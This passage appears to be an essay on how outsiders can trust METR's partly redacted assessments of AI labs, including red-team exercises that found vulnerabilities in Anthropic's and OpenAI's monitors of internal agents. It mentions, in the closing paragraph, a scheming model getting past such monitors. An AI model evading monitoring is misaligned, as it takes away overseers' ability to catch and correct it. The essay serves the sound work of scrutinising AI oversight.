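Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had seen no sign of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Readers have to take this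 finding, which may be one of METR's most important, largely on trust.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, and the public can't tell whether each redaction was necessary.

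Less redaction is possible. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it names.

People who can't see the evidence have to judge the evaluator. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, though it depends on companies for access. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report used a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. This record makes it less likely that METR approves whatever it receives, but it doesn't show how often METR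 is right. METR also relied on Anthropic's own data, so anything missing from the data could mislead them both.

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by attacking a safeguard instead of reviewing an argument about it. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises from 2026, each lasting three weeks. In one, a METR employee tested some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, employees of METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both. A successful attack proves that a monitor has a vulnerability, so nobody has to rate how convincing the finding is. If the testers had found nothing, the companies would still have had to judge how much they could infer from three weeks of failed attacks by people about what a scheming model could do.
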